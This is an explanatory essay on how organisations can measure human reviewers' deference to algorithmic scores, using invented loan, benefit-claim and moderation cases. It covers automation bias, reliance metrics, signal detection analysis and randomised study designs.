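# Measuring how far human reviewers defer to algorithmic scores in lending, public benefits and content moderation

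## Scores, reviewers and what it means to defer

Many organisations now make decisions about people in two stages. A statistical model or AI system produces a score, which is a number or category about one case, and a reviewer with authority over the case looks at the score and decides. The reviewer may be a loan officer, a benefits caseworker or a content moderator. Software applies the same calculation to every case, and people notice things missing from the file, so the two together might decide better than either alone. But the reviewer may do whatever the score suggests, in which case human review adds little. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) repeats an older warning that people become a rubber stamp for decisions an algorithm has prepared, because they lack the time, context or skills to do better.

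Testing whether that happens requires separate measurements of how much the score changes reviewers' decisions and how often reviewers catch the mistake when the score is wrong. Loose vocabulary has made both measurements harder. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), recent research has often overlooked the difference between following a system (reliance) and following it when one should (appropriate reliance).

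### Three files

The loan and the post below are invented. The benefit claim follows a real British system, with an invented claimant.

A woman who runs a catering van applies to her bank for a £15,000 loan to buy a second one. The bank's software compares her statements and credit history with those of past borrowers and estimates a 14% probability of default. The bank's rule is to decline above 10%, so the score's recommendation, meaning the action it implies under the organisation's rules, is to decline. A loan officer reads the file and interviews her. He learns that lean winters are normal in her trade and that two schools have just signed contracts with her for lunches. He still declines the loan. She asks the bank to reconsider, and one of his colleagues opens the same file, which shows the 14% score at the top of the screen.

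A man who has just claimed Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, asks for an advance to cover him until his first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs such requests through a model before paying. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes it as a supervised machine learning classifier, a program that sorts new cases using patterns found in labelled old ones. *Good decision making*, in the legal magazine Counsel, explains that each claimant gets a risk score and staff review the requests above a threshold. Suppose this man opened his bank account nine days ago, after leaving a shared home, and that new accounts were common among past frauds. An agent sees the flag, checks his documents, and pays or refuses. If she refuses, he can ask the department to look again.

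Her decision also goes back into the algorithm as data, according to a graphic in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), so an agent who refuses a request because of a flag may help to confirm the pattern that produced it. The graphic also shows payment stopping during the check, but the department later dropped that step, according to the headline *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. In the written answer that UK Parliament published as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister stated that the department uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The flag in this file therefore leads only to a staff review of the request.

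A woman receives a racist threat and posts a screenshot of it with the caption "this was in my inbox this morning". The platform's classifier analyzes the text in the image, returns a 93% probability of hateful content, and places the post in a moderator's queue with the label "remove". The platform's written rules allow people to quote abuse in order to condemn it. The moderator removes the post, the woman appeals, and another moderator reviews it.

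### What reviewers see, and which cases they see

The caterer's score is a probability, but many organisations show something coarser. In the college admissions office studied in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), officers saw a band from 1 to 10. A flag is coarser still, since the DWP agent's flag would look the same for a request just over the threshold and for one far above it. A label such as "remove" replaces the number with an action. Coarser scores are quicker to use, but they make it harder for the reviewer to tell a close call from a clear one.

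The admissions bands also show that a score need not carry a recommendation. The university set no cut-offs, and no applicant advanced or dropped out on the score alone. A score of 3 could sway an officer, but she had no recommendation to override.

Which cases people review also varies. The loan officer reads every application. For this check, the DWP agent sees only requests above the threshold, so she can't catch what the model misses. Other organisations add a second check on overrides, the decisions that go against a recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They see a score from 1 to 20, and above a certain level of predicted risk they need a supervisor's approval to leave a call uninvestigated. A rule like that makes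 it easier to follow a high score than to override it.

### Agreement, deference and error

Suppose the bank finds that its officers' decisions match the recommendation in 92 files out of 100. That agreement tells the bank very little about the score's influence, because most of those files were probably easy and the officers would have reached the same answer without the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the methodological rule that when a person's own first decision already matched the advice, no one can infer reliance from the final decision.

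Deference is the part of the decision caused by seeing the score. For the caterer, the test is whether the same officer would have declined the same file if the screen had shown no score or a different one, say 6%. These are different comparisons, because an officer might read every file more carefully when a score appears but ignore its value. Lee and colleagues compared different scores. They randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score for each of 19,545 applications, and found little evidence that a more favourable score raised an applicant's chance of admission. Their measure doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Their result also shows that deference can be close to zero in a working institution.

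The benefit claim is more complicated because the flag formally requires only a check, and the agent complies by checking. We can speak of an override only if we stipulate that refusing the claim follows the flag and paying it goes against the flag. DWP has reported that over three years the model identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that an agent then rejected after review. Under that stipulation, these are agreements with the flag, but the count does not show how many of the same requests agents would have rejected if they had reviewed them without a flag. The flag also selected the requests for review. This selection is not deference, though it may well matter more than any influence the flag had on the agents' judgement.

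Everything so far applies whether the score is right or wrong. A score is wrong if its recommendation differs from what a stated benchmark supports. For the post, the benchmark is the platform's rule on quoted abuse, and under that rule "remove" is wrong. The moderator who removes the post makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation to act. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no flag. For example, the benefits model gives a low score to a request made with a stolen identity, and the employee handling it pays without noticing that two documents give different birthdays. If no employee looked at the request, the fault lies in how the department chose cases for review, not with a reviewer.

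Automation bias means following a recommendation despite available information that shows it to be wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat the contrary information as part of the concept. A pilot who obeys a faulty instruction shows the bias if his instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. They count information as available only if someone competent in the role could recognise the conflict with reasonable effort. By this definition, a moderator who follows a wrong score because the screen cuts off the caption, or because there are only three seconds to review each post, does not show automation bias.

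They also separate a weak form of the bias from a strong one. A loan officer who never opens the caterer's contracts shows the weak form. An officer who reads them, concludes that she would probably repay, and still declines her application because of the 14% shows the strong form. The second officer may have good grounds to trust the model above himself, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such deference can still be biased. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is likely to be creditworthy, though he is not confident. He knows that the model's data contain too few people who earn that way, but he defers to it because his general experience with the system has been good. They argue that if his decision proves incorrect, it was biased.

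This argument is half convincing. The officer knows about the gap in the data, which is a specific reason to distrust this score for this applicant, and he is at fault for ignoring it. But the outcome is no further evidence against him. An officer who follows a model with a better record than his own will still sometimes turn away a person who would have repaid, so one bad result doesn't show whether he was biased or unlucky.

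The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means giving a score less weight than its accuracy warrants. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it as a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it err. For example, a loan officer is algorithm-averse if he has dismissed a model's scores ever since he saw it misjudge a florist, even though the model predicts default better than he does. If the model doesn't predict default better, he may be right to dismiss its scores.

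### When following the score is the better decision

Deferring to a score can improve decisions. If the bank's model predicts default more accurately than its officers do, an officer who moves towards the score will on average make better decisions for both the bank and its customers. Jovchevski and colleagues define epistemic deference as treating another's judgement as more authoritative simply because of where it comes from, which is a state of mind rather than a causal effect. They accept that it can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check. An organisation should want its reviewers to defer selectively, which means deferring heavily when the score is right and little when it is wrong. Reviewers can do this whether their average level of deference is high or low.

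A second reason not to judge quality by the rate of agreement is that a score usually measures only one of the things a decision depends on. The benefits model estimates the risk of fraud, but not what happens to the claimant if the money does not come. The caterer's 14% leaves out how much the bank would recover by selling a nearly new van. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same observation about the Allegheny hotline, where predicted risk is considered alongside resources, recent investigations and what the caller said. Staff there may trust the score as an estimate of risk and still decide against it, so adherence is a poor measure of trust, and an override does not prove algorithm aversion.

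### From the cockpit to the credit file

The term automation bias comes from aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulator study, published by Kathleen Mosier and others in 1992, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and divided them into errors of commission and errors of omission.

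The psychologist Linda Skitka then asked whether people would have missed the same events without automation. *Automation* reports her study for NASA, in which 80 students flew a simple simulator, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map could not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68.

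The total performance in that experiment was a reason to keep the aid, but the results on the planted failures were a reason to scrap it. The right choice depends on how often the aid fails outside the laboratory and how much harm a failure does, and the experiment could not determine either.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that adding a co-pilot reduced neither omission nor commission errors. Telling students to verify the aid's directives did not help either, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand made fewer commission errors than those with ordinary training (2.59 out of six, against 3.84), but just as many omission errors. These results may not apply directly to a bank's appeals desk, since the co-pilots were undergraduates who also had multiplication problems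 to finish. They are still a reason to test whether a second reviewer helps before relying on one.

Later writers applied this vocabulary to decisions about people. In *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, Gsenger and Strle (2021) applied it to credit scoring, where they found little research of that kind. By then the meaning of "automation bias" had begun to shift. They associate it with wrong advice and use "complacency" for failures to notice when the system gives no advice, but then list omission errors among the effects of automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Mosier's definition referred to errors, which an experimenter can count, but a tendency has to be inferred, so two studies that both report "automation bias" may have measured different things.

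The larger change was in the task. A cockpit instrument shows a present fact, such as whether the engine is on fire, which the pilot can check against another gauge. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this a diagnostic task, and contrast it with prognostic (predictive) tasks, which concern what someone will do later. They observe that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used predictive ones, and they take the type of task as a sign of which problem will dominate. They may be right, but the pattern may also reflect what each group of researchers happened to study, since missed warnings are a natural topic for research on pilots' instruments, and ignored advice for research on sales forecasts.

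Of the three files, the benefit claim is diagnostic, even though the model's output is a risk, because documents can show whether the man is who he claims to be. The post is also diagnostic, though moderators may disagree about what the rule means. The loan is predictive. If the caterer repays in full, that does not show that her score of 14% was wrong, because about 86 in every 100 applicants with an accurate score of 14% will repay. To show that it was wrong, one would need evidence about the estimate itself, for example that an income figure was entered incorrectly or that the model performs badly for seasonal traders.

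## Measures of deference and error detection, with a worked example

A bank can measure how far its loan officers follow the score in several ways, and the results can conflict. The same decisions can show that the score made them more accurate but much worse at catching its mistakes. The invented example below, of 1,000 loan files, shows how this happens.

### The files and the procedure

Each file calls for a decision to approve or decline. A single repaid loan doesn't prove a score wrong, so suppose the bank asks a panel of senior underwriters to decide every file under its written lending policy, with all the documents but without the score. The panel's decisions are the benchmark. The score's recommendation matches the panel's decision on 900 files and differs on 100.

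The reviewers then read each file and give an answer, see the score, and answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who decides and the advisor is the source of advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adopted it because without a first answer nobody can tell what the person would have decided alone. It is now the usual method. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used some version of it, although 20 of the 22 also recruited lay people rather than professionals.

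| | Score right (900 files) | Score wrong (100 files) | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| First answer differs from the score | 210 | 60 | 270 |
| Reviewer switches to the score | 150 | 36 | 186 |
| Second answer right | 840 | 24 | 864 |

Without the score, the reviewers are right on 750 files, or 75%. After seeing it, they correct 150 of their 210 errors in the first group and abandon 36 of their 60 right answers in the second. If nobody changes an answer that already matched the score, they finish with 840 + 24 = 864 right answers, or 86.4%.

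So the score raised accuracy by 11.4 points. But the score alone would have been right on 900 files, so by this benchmark the reviewers made the bank's decisions worse. Sixteen of the 22 experiments in the review reported final accuracy. Final accuracy is a sensible first measure, but it does not show how reviewers handled the 100 wrong scores.

### Agreement and overrides

The simplest measures need only the recommendation and the final decision:

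agreement rate = decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions

override rate = decisions that go against the recommendation ÷ all decisions

The reviewers' final decisions match the recommendation in 840 files where it is right and 76 where it is wrong. Agreement is therefore 916 ÷ 1,000, or 91.6%, and the override rate is 8.4%. A bank can calculate both from ordinary records, without a benchmark or asking anyone to answer twice. However, the reviewers' first answers already matched the recommendation in 730 files (690 where both were right and 40 where both were wrong), so only 186 of the 916 agreements came from a change of mind.

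Agreement also says little about accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make this precise by dividing both agreement and overrides into correct and wrong ones:

score accuracy = correct agreement + wrong overrides

final accuracy = correct agreement + correct overrides

In the example, the score alone is right on 84.0% + 6.0% = 90% of files, and the reviewers are right on 84.0% + 2.4% = 86.4%. Suppose the bank knows only that its reviewers overrode 84 scores. If all 84 scores were wrong, the reviewers would be right on 984 of the 1,000 files. If all 84 were right, they would be right on 816. An agreement rate of 91.6% is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 81.6% to 98.4%. Overriding 84 files at random would give an accuracy of about 83.3%, so these reviewers choose their overrides better than chance, but not by much.

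Accurate figures from the same set of reviews can suggest opposite conclusions, depending on which cases an auditor examines. Of the 84 overrides, 24 were correct, so an auditor who examined only overrides might conclude that reviewers should override less. But reviewers also followed 76 of the 100 wrong scores, and an auditor who examined only those might conclude that they should override more.

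### Switches and weight on advice

With a first answer on record, the bank can restrict the count to files where the score could have changed something:

switch rate = answers changed to match the recommendation ÷ first answers that differed from it

The switch rate is 186 ÷ 270, or 68.9%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both this measure and the agreement rate in an experiment where 249 people answered logic questions with the help of an AI system. The switch rate measures deference better than the agreement rate does, but some reviewers would change their minds on a second reading without seeing a score, and only a comparison group can show how many. It also counts the 150 good switches together with the 36 bad ones.

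Another limitation is that reviewers can move a long way towards a score without changing their decision. If they give numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the reviewer ignored the score, and 1 means that she adopted it. The caterer's score is 14% and the bank's cut-off is 10%. An officer who first estimates 4% and then 9% has a weight of 0.5 and still approves the loan. A colleague who goes from 9% to 11% has a weight of 0.4 but switches from approving the loan to declining it. The switch rate would count only the colleague, although the officer moved further.

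Weight on advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the score, and a small revision can produce an extreme value when the two are close. If the score is 14%, an officer who moves from 13% to 15% gets a weight of 2. Averages can also be ambiguous, since 0.5 can mean that every reviewer moved halfway to the score or that half adopted it and half ignored it. When the only answers are approve and decline, each weight is 0 or 1, and the average over the 270 disputed files equals the switch rate.

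### Catching wrong scores

None of the measures so far, apart from accuracy, requires anyone to know which scores are wrong. The next one does:

error detection rate = wrong scores whose recommendation the reviewer rejects ÷ all wrong scores

The reviewers reject 24 of the 100 wrong scores, a detection rate of 24%. Their first answers, given before they saw the scores, went against 60 of them. That 60% is the share of the score's errors they would have avoided by working alone, so it is the right figure to compare with the 24%, although it is not itself a detection rate. The drop from 60% to 24% would alarm anyone relying on the reviewers as a safeguard.

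Reporting this rate separately matters because a combined figure can improve while error detection does not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised the share of trials in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

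The error detection rate has a gap too. In 36 of the 76 missed errors the score drew the reviewer away from a right answer, while in the other 40 the reviewer was wrong from the start and the score merely confirmed it. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the confirmed answers, right and wrong, because they reveal nothing about reliance, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected to match a right recommendation ÷ all wrong first answers that met a right recommendation

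relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against a wrong recommendation ÷ all right first answers that met a wrong recommendation

In the example, relative AI reliance is 150 ÷ 210, or 71.4%, and relative self-reliance is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%.

The meaning of "over-reliance" depends on which decisions are excluded, so a percentage means very little without its denominator. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways to classify the same decisions. Under the traditional scheme, reviewers over-relied on the score whenever they followed a wrong one, which they did in 76 of 100 cases (76%). Under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, only 36 of 60 cases (60%) count as over-reliance. The third scheme, technology dominance, uses the label "beneficial over-reliance" for the 150 files where a reviewer corrected a mistake by following the score.

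Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios are most useful together. A relative self-reliance of 40% means that reviewers deferred to the score in 60% of the disputes where it was wrong, compared with 71.4% of the disputes where it was right. The gap of about 11 points measures how well they told the two situations apart. A reviewer who settled every dispute by coin toss would have a gap of zero.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why the gap matters. About 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means that when the advice contradicted them, participants gave way to 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice. The high self-reliance figure therefore reflects how seldom they changed their minds, and it is hard to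 accept Schemmer and colleagues' view that it is a sign participants could recognise wrong advice.

When the system also highlighted the words behind its prediction, participants deferred to 38.9% of correct advice and 30.5% of incorrect advice. They seemed better able to tell the two apart, although the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

### Sensitivity and threshold

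A reviewer may miss wrong scores because they look the same to her as right ones, or because she wants very strong grounds before she overrides anything. Signal detection theory, which Schoeffer and colleagues mention as one way to study how people spot AI errors, offers a way to separate these explanations. Treat a wrong score as the signal and an override as the reviewer's report that she has noticed one. The calculation needs the final decisions, the benchmark, and two rates:

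hit rate = wrong scores overridden ÷ all wrong scores

false alarm rate = right scores overridden ÷ all right scores

The standard model assumes that every file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion about the score. Suspicion varies from file to file along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong scores sits higher than the curve for right ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides, measured from the midpoint between the curves:

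d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

After seeing the score, the reviewers have a hit rate of 24% and a false alarm rate of 60 ÷ 900, or 6.7%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.79 and a threshold of 1.10. For comparison, counting each first answer that differs from the score as an override gives a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 23.3%, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a threshold of 0.24.

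So sensitivity fell somewhat while the threshold rose a great deal. If the threshold had risen to 1.10 with sensitivity still at 0.98, the reviewers would have caught 27% of the wrong scores, so the higher threshold accounts for about 33 of the 36 percentage points they lost. On this analysis, the reviewers kept most of their ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones, but they need to be much more suspicious before they act. This conclusion depends on the assumption that suspicion follows bell curves, which a single pair of rates can't test.

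A high threshold can be reasonable, because when nine scores in ten are right, a vague suspicion is usually a false alarm. If both kinds of error are equally serious, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.79 would maximise her accuracy by raising the threshold further, to about 2.8. She would then catch roughly 1% of wrong scores and be right about 90% of the time. A bank that rewarded these reviewers for accuracy alone would therefore give them an incentive to let nearly all wrong scores through.

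### Following too often, or following in the wrong files

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet in the same experiments most of the errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. The 1,000 files show the same contradiction. The reviewers' accuracy with the score was 86.4%, between the 75% they reached alone and the score's own 90%. Of their 136 errors, 76 came from following a wrong score and 60 from rejecting a right one.

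Their solution is to compare the reviewers with an imaginary decision-maker who must choose, in each file, between the reviewer's first answer and the score. She makes perfect use of whatever information she has. Guo and colleagues define five quantities:

- The reliance level is the probability of choosing the score when the two answers differ. In the example it equals the switch rate, 68.9%.
- The rational baseline is the best result she could get without looking at individual files, by always following whichever source is better on average. Here that is the score, at 90%.
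- The rational benchmark, R, is the best result she could get by looking at each file and at both answers.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rm, is the best result she could get if she had to follow the score exactly as often as the real reviewers do.
- Behavioural performance, B, is what the reviewers achieved, 86.4%.

The shortfall between R and B then has two parts, each expressed as a fraction of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark:

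reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ (R − baseline)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ (R − baseline)

To calculate these, one has to know what information the files contain. Suppose the only useful clue in them is whether the applicant is a seasonal trader. Of the 270 disputed files, 70 involve seasonal traders, and in those the reviewer's first answer was right in 50 and the score in 20. In the other 200, the score was right in 190 and the reviewer in 10. The ideal decision-maker would side with the reviewer on all the seasonal traders and with the score on everyone else. She would be right on 690 + 50 + 190 = 930 files, so R is 93%.

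An ideal decision-maker would follow the score in 200 of the 270 disputes (74.1%), while the real reviewers followed it in 186. If she could follow it only 186 times, she would side with the reviewer in 14 more of the ordinary files and lose 12.6 right answers on average, which brings Rm to 91.7%. The real reviewers got 864 files right, 66 fewer than the ideal. They lost 12.6 of those 66 by following the score too rarely and 53.4 by following it in the wrong files. Dividing each number by the 30-file gap between baseline and benchmark gives a reliance loss of 0.42 and a discrimination loss of 1.78.

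By this definition, the reviewers under-rely on the score, even though they miss 76% of its errors. Making them generally more sceptical of it would probably do harm, because they already follow it too seldom. Teaching them that it performs poorly for seasonal traders could recover about four times as much as any change in how often they follow it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong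 questions.

The gap between baseline and benchmark is also worth estimating before an experiment begins. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI could do better together.

The weak point of the method is the benchmark. The seasonal-trader clue was easy to use because many files shared it, but real loan files contain free text, and each one is unique. If the calculation treats every file as its own type, it assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows every outcome in advance. In the example she would then be right on 960 files, all except the 40 where both the reviewer and the score were wrong. Guo and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound. They get a lower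 bound by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data held back from the grouping. With 960 as the benchmark, the reviewers lose 24 files through their reliance level and 72 through poor discrimination. Poor discrimination is still the larger loss here, but it might not be in another set of files.

The result also depends on how serious each error is. The example gives every right decision the same value, but a bank may lose far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one. The framework can account for this by scoring decisions in money or any other payoff, but someone has to specify the payoffs.

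### When the score stops helping

In the example, seeing the score raises the reviewers' accuracy from 76.7% to 93.3% on files where it is right, a gain of 16.7 points. On files where it is wrong, their accuracy falls from 60% to 24%, a loss of 36 points. If p is the share of scores that are wrong, the gains and losses cancel out when

16.7 × (1 − p) = 36 × p

which gives p = 16.7 ÷ 52.7, or about 32%. Beyond that point the reviewers would do better if they never saw the score.

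Reviewers who see the score correct 24% of the wrong scores and wrongly override 6.7% of the right ones, so they do better than the score alone only when more than about 22% of scores are wrong. Between this lower crossing point and the upper one at 32%, they do better than either reviewers or the score alone.

| Share of scores that are wrong | Reviewers alone | Score alone | Reviewers with the score |
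|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| 25% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| 35% | 70.8% | 65.0% | 69.1% |

This is a problem for the pass-or-fail definition that Schemmer and colleagues propose alongside the two ratios. Under that definition, reliance is appropriate if people with advice outperform both themselves alone and the AI alone. In the table, the reviewers fail at 10%, pass at 25% and fail again at 35%, even though they treat right and wrong scores in exactly the same way throughout. The definition is therefore a poor test of the reviewers, though it is a reasonable test of whether the whole arrangement is worth having.

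The 32% figure assumes that the reviewers' habits stay fixed while the score gets worse. That could happen if, say, a recession changed who defaults and the officers did not notice for a year. If they noticed, they would presumably switch less often, and the score would do less damage.

### Why a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute

People sometimes notice when an algorithm's recommendations are poor. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had 435 people play a game in which they picked squares on a map to drill for oil, with recommendations of high, medium or low accuracy. Players stayed close to the better recommendations. With the low-accuracy system, they soon drilled about as far from the recommended square as two random points on the map are from each other. Each click revealed its yield at once, an advantage that loan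 officers lack.

Afterwards the players filled in a questionnaire about their confidence in the system, its reliability and similar qualities. The median acceptance score differed by less than 5 points out of 40 between the accuracy levels, and many players who had almost entirely ignored the worst system still gave it a moderate rating. An organisation that used only the questionnaire would have had little warning that its system was bad.

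Part of the trouble is that the questionnaire measures trust, while the behaviour shows reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as an attitude towards a whole system that develops over time, and reliance as what a person does with a particular recommendation. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Staff at the Allegheny hotline may trust a score and still decide against it, and a loan officer who distrusts a score may follow it when short of time. A study by He and colleagues also found that people's general readiness to trust strongly influenced their trust in the AI system, so a high rating may reflect the respondent as much as the system.

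People's reports of their trust and reliance are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also followed its advice more often, but the correlation of 0.425 leaves about 82% of the variation in following unexplained. Even a perfect correlation would predict only how often people follow advice, not whether they follow it in the right cases. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people with more trust accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Highlighting words in the reviews changed how often people followed right advice, but their average trust barely changed (4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, on a seven-point scale).

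Questionnaires may still help to explain why a reviewer behaves as she does. They can't supply any of the numbers in the 1,000-file example.

### What the first answer does to the second

Most of those numbers depend on the reviewer's first answer, and asking for it can reduce the deference being measured. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case is mentally prepared when the advice arrives and may cling to her own answer. They suggest this could partly explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice. A study by He and colleagues, which used the same procedure, cites earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking for a first decision was one of several techniques that reduced over-reliance.

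The caterer's second reviewer opened a file with the 14% already at the top of the screen, and he never recorded an answer of his own. Reviewers in his position would probably follow the score more often than the 68.9% in the example and catch fewer than 24% of its errors. It is less certain how much difference recording an answer first makes. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, some participants estimated a defendant's risk of re-arrest before they saw the AI's estimate, and others saw it from the start. The two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and questioned whether the groups were so similar, because the best achievable results also differed between them.

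Schoeffer and colleagues avoid the problem by studying only decisions where the score and the file arrive together. A bank that did the same could still calculate agreement, error detection, and the sensitivity and threshold of its reviewers' final decisions. It could not calculate the switch rate, weight on advice, Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, or the division of losses in Guo and colleagues' framework, because these all require reviewers to answer once before seeing the score. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on decisions that people made without advice and using it to predict the missing answers, though they accept that this too would be an approximation. The bank could also withhold the score from some reviewers at random and estimate the fall from 60% to 24% without asking anyone to answer twice, but it would not know which individual decisions the score had changed.

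## Research designs that isolate the effect of seeing a score

A loan officer and a credit model may agree because both use the same file, and asking the officer to decide before she sees the score may change how she uses it. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing groups of files that are alike except for what the reviewers saw.

Suppose a lender scores applications from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a recommendation to approve. The lender takes 2,000 applications that scored 8 or more and randomly splits them in half. Officers approve 80% of the applications in the half where they see the score and 72% in the half where they don't. Officers who see the score agree with the recommendation 80% of the time, but they would have approved 72% anyway, so seeing the score raises approvals by 8 percentage points.

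The 8 points are a net figure. The score may have turned 80 refusals in every 1,000 files into approvals, or it may have turned 100 refusals into approvals and 20 approvals into refusals, because some officers distrust a file that looks too good. Nobody can tell which, since officers decide each file only once. The figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points for 1,000 files in each half. With 100 files in each half, the interval would be about −4 to 20 points, and the lender couldn't rule out that the score had no effect.

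### Hiding the score at random

If reviewers see the score for a randomly chosen half of cases, the two halves are alike on average in everything else, including information that nobody records, such as the impression an applicant makes in an interview. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and others, sets out statistical methods for such trials and applies them to a risk score for judges making pretrial release decisions. According to Lee and colleagues, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, and *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, by Eiermann and colleagues, report randomised trials in child protection.

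If a lender shows scores on a random half of each officer's files, officers may learn which kinds of application the model scores poorly and apply that lesson to the other half, which shrinks the measured effect. The lender could avoid this by randomising officers instead of files, but with ten officers in each group, one unusually strict officer can shift the group's approval rate.

If a fixed budget means that each extra approval in one half of the experiment uses up money for a loan in the other, the difference between the halves overstates the effect of giving everyone the score. Officers may also read a file more carefully when the score is left blank than they would if the bank had never bought a model.

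### Having the score and looking at it

The lender controls whether the score is available, but not whether an officer looks at it. Suppose the score sits behind a tab, and the software's logs show that officers opened the tab for 500 of the 1,000 files that had one. Availability added 80 approvals across the 1,000 files. If it made no difference to the files where nobody opened the tab, all 80 came from the other 500:

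effect of seeing the score = effect of availability ÷ share of files where the officer looked = 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points

Comparing the files where officers looked at the score with the files where they didn't can mislead, because officers may look mainly when a file is difficult. Suppose they open the tab for half the files, mainly difficult ones, and approve 76% of those and 84% of the rest. The score then appears to reduce approvals by 8 points. Without the score, officers would still have approved 84% of the files where they didn't open the tab. Since they approve 72% overall without it, they would have approved only 60% of the files where they did. Seeing the score raised approvals of those files from 60% to 76%.

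Researchers call the 8 points an intention-to-treat effect. It is the right number for a lender deciding whether to install the tool. The 16 points are closer to what a psychologist studying deference wants to know, but they describe only the files that officers chose to look up. They also depend on the assumption that the tool affects decisions only when officers open the tab to see the score. That assumption fails if, for example, an officer expects an auditor to compare her decisions with the scores and so becomes more cautious even when she leaves the tab closed.

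### Choosing at random between models that disagree

Researchers can test whether the presence of a score affects decisions by hiding it, but to test whether its value matters, they need to show reviewers different scores for similar cases. They could do this with false scores, but Lee and colleagues considered it unethical to deliberately disadvantage some applicants, so their college admissions experiment randomised which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score.

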